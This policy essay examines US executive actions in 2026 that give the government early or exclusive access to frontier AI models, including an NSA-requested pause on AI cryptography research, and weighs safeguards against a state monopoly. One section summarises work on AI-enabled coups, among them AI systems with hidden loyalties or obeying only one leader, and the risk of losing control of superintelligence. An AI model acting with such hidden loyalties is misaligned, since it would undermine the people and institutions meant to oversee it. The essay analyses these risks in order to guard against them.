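Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out and prevent cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

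Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with the government. If a company finished such a model every 90 days and used the full 30 days each time, the government would have a newer model than the company's outside partners about a third of the time. Under the order, nothing in the section containing this framework authorizes mandatory licensing of model releases.

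Three days later, the president signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Together, the two documents set up early access for the government and instruct agencies to use the best models widely. Neither gives the government exclusive use of a model, but a pause could make its early access permanent.

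The framework soon looked less voluntary. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It got permission for a broad launch in early July. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

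The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president could secretly give a new model to his own party before an election and deny it to the other. The center offers no evidence that this has happened, and it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The objection to secret licensing extends beyond the president's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the order the start of an involuntary licensing system, and cited the shutdown and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof.

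The government may be doing more than these cases show. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA's reviews were in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He thought the agency was acting sensibly. He may well be right, but the public cannot check whether officials stopped using the models they kept from everyone else.

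### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

The reported pause in cryptography research is the closest thing yet to an AI slowdown that does not restrict a state program. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the government. The NSA then asked AI companies to stop this research. Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report published by Geo News, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped, and one said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. But VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

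Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause in their statement of December 5. They wrote that they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and that they were withholding their methods. They added that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like an argument against a pause but does not contradict the reports that one was under way. They also wrote that they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so their silence about a pause is weak evidence either way.

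The NSA has good reason to want some delay. Banks and websites need time to replace weak encryption, and a thief who stole the companies' methods could use them in the meantime. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies handle such research. But breaking codes is also part of the NSA's job, and nobody has reported that the agency paused its own work.

According to Reuters, the NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. AI company staff would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any important result first. Some foreign cryptographers feared that the American government would classify their discoveries and bar them from reading their own work. Such a policy would resemble the "born secret" rule of 1946. It was unclear whether the proposals would become binding or who would enforce them.

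The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He is probably right about rules that bind only Americans. The US government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up. But an international pause would bind foreign companies too, and every government that joined would have a reason to continue its own classified research.

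### Would a race concentrate power even more?

People who fear a government monopoly worry about unfair access, but also that a leader could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that such a leader has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that obey only the head of an institution, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to abilities such as planning a campaign or hacking a rival's computers. A pause that left the best models on classified networks would increase the danger from exclusive access, even in a democracy.

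Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help an authoritarian government, because it centralizes chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Stopping anyone from building it would give societies time to create better institutions.

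This reply is strongest if superintelligence is near and would obey its makers. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would obey anyone, and they mainly fear that people would lose control. They also compare their treaty with a future in which the public has little oversight of AI companies. Laws that made companies share power with courts, legislatures and outside auditors might leave power less concentrated than a race or a pause would.

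The disagreement can be put as a comparison of risks. Let H be the harm if a small group controlled a superintelligence, and h the smaller harm if a government monopolized models like today's. Let p be the chance of the first outcome without a pause, q the chance of the second under a pause, and b the chance that a government uses its position under the pause to build superintelligence anyway. The pause is the safer choice on this measure if

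q × h + b × H < p × H

Suppose h is a tenth of H, p is 20% and q is 60%. The pause is then safer if b is below 14%, even though it makes some kind of monopoly three times as likely. These figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends heavily on whether anything stops a government from training a stronger model once the companies have stopped.

### Safeguards against a monopoly

No single safeguard deals with withheld models, control of chips and classified research at once.

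| Safeguard | Stops a state from keeping better models? | Stops it from controlling the chips? | Stops it from monopolizing research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits on state use | Yes | No | No |
| Private ownership under monitoring | No | Partly | No |
| Shared control of stored models | Yes, while they stay locked | No | No |
| Review by courts and legislatures | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Independent evaluators with clearances | Partly | No | Partly |
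| Expiry dates | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Joint international project | Yes, for any one member | Partly | Partly |

**Equal limits on state use** would bar a government from running any model it withheld from everyone else. The draft by Scher and colleagues applies its training cap to states but has no such rule on use. Armed forces would object, since a model that finds software flaws is useful for defense and dangerous to release. A milder rule would let an agency use a withheld model only if some body outside the executive could use it too. Congress, for example, could then use the model to examine what the agency was doing with it. Davidson and colleagues similarly want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent groups so that each can check the others.

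**Private ownership under monitoring** would let companies keep their chips while inspectors checked how the chips were used. Monitoring does not require state ownership, and the United States has allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel under license since 1964. A private owner can go to court, and its engineers would notice if soldiers arrived. But the June shutdown shows that a government can control what a company does with its chips without owning them, so this safeguard would work only with limits on the orders officials may give.

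**Shared control of stored models** would suit models that are too dangerous for anyone to use during the pause. Engineers could encrypt a model and divide the key by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. They hide the key as the number a in a curve,

y = a + bx + cx²

and give each of five holders one point on the curve. Any three points are enough to work out a, but two points reveal nothing about it. The holders might be the president, each house of Congress, a court and a foreign government. If a plotter had a 20% chance of winning over each holder independently, the chance of getting at least three would be about 6%. The plotter might do much better if the holders belonged to the same party. The method also fails if an agency has kept another copy, or once the holders unlock the model for someone to use.

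**Review by courts and legislatures** could limit all three routes to a monopoly, but only if judges and lawmakers know what to review. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be temporary, disclosed and open to challenge in court, and perhaps for Congress to be able to overrule it. Rasser proposes an agency, set up by law, that would examine security claims about every developer's models in the same way. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. A company could not currently enforce the executive order's promise of no licensing without relying on some other law, because the order states that it creates no rights against the government.

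Secret research is the hardest case for judges. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" rule violates free speech. Congress kept itself better informed. The 1946 act created a joint committee of 18 members and required the Atomic Energy Commission to report its work to them. The committee knew a great deal, but it came to promote nuclear energy more than it restrained the commission.

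**Independent evaluators with security clearances** could find out which models an agency runs and whether a secret method needs to stay secret. VandeHei writes that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test top models for the government. But the NSA would also benefit from keeping some of them, so it should not be the only judge. The executive grants clearances and can take them away, so evaluators would be more independent if they had fixed terms and could report to Congress without asking the agency first. They could do little to stop a government from seizing chips, though they might warn Congress beforehand.

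**Expiry dates** would end emergency powers over chips, models and research unless lawmakers renewed them. The training cap itself should not have an expiry date, because that would give every government a date on which to restart the race. Scher and colleagues expect that a pause might have to last decades. But lawmakers tend to renew security powers. In 2008 Congress let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants and set an expiry date for the power. It renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A power that comes up for renewal every two years, with a 90% chance of being renewed each time, will last 20 years on average. Renewal debates can still force agencies to explain themselves and accept changes.

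**A jointly run international project** would stop any one member from having the best models to itself. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as a possible condition for lifting the pause, but they don't want one to start building superintelligence now, because nobody knows how to make it safe. The American report behind Baruch's plan suggested spreading nuclear plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs. An AI project could likewise place its computers in several countries and divide the key to each model among them.

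Knowledge is harder to confine to the project, because scientists could take its methods home to their armed forces. Classified national research would therefore still need inspection. The members would also have to decide whether to hand over their own best models before the project had proved itself, a question close to the one Baruch and Gromyko could not settle. Countries outside the project would still face a monopoly, held by several governments instead of one. They might accept it if they could use the finished models and had some say in running the project, but offering that would require the members to give up part of their advantage.
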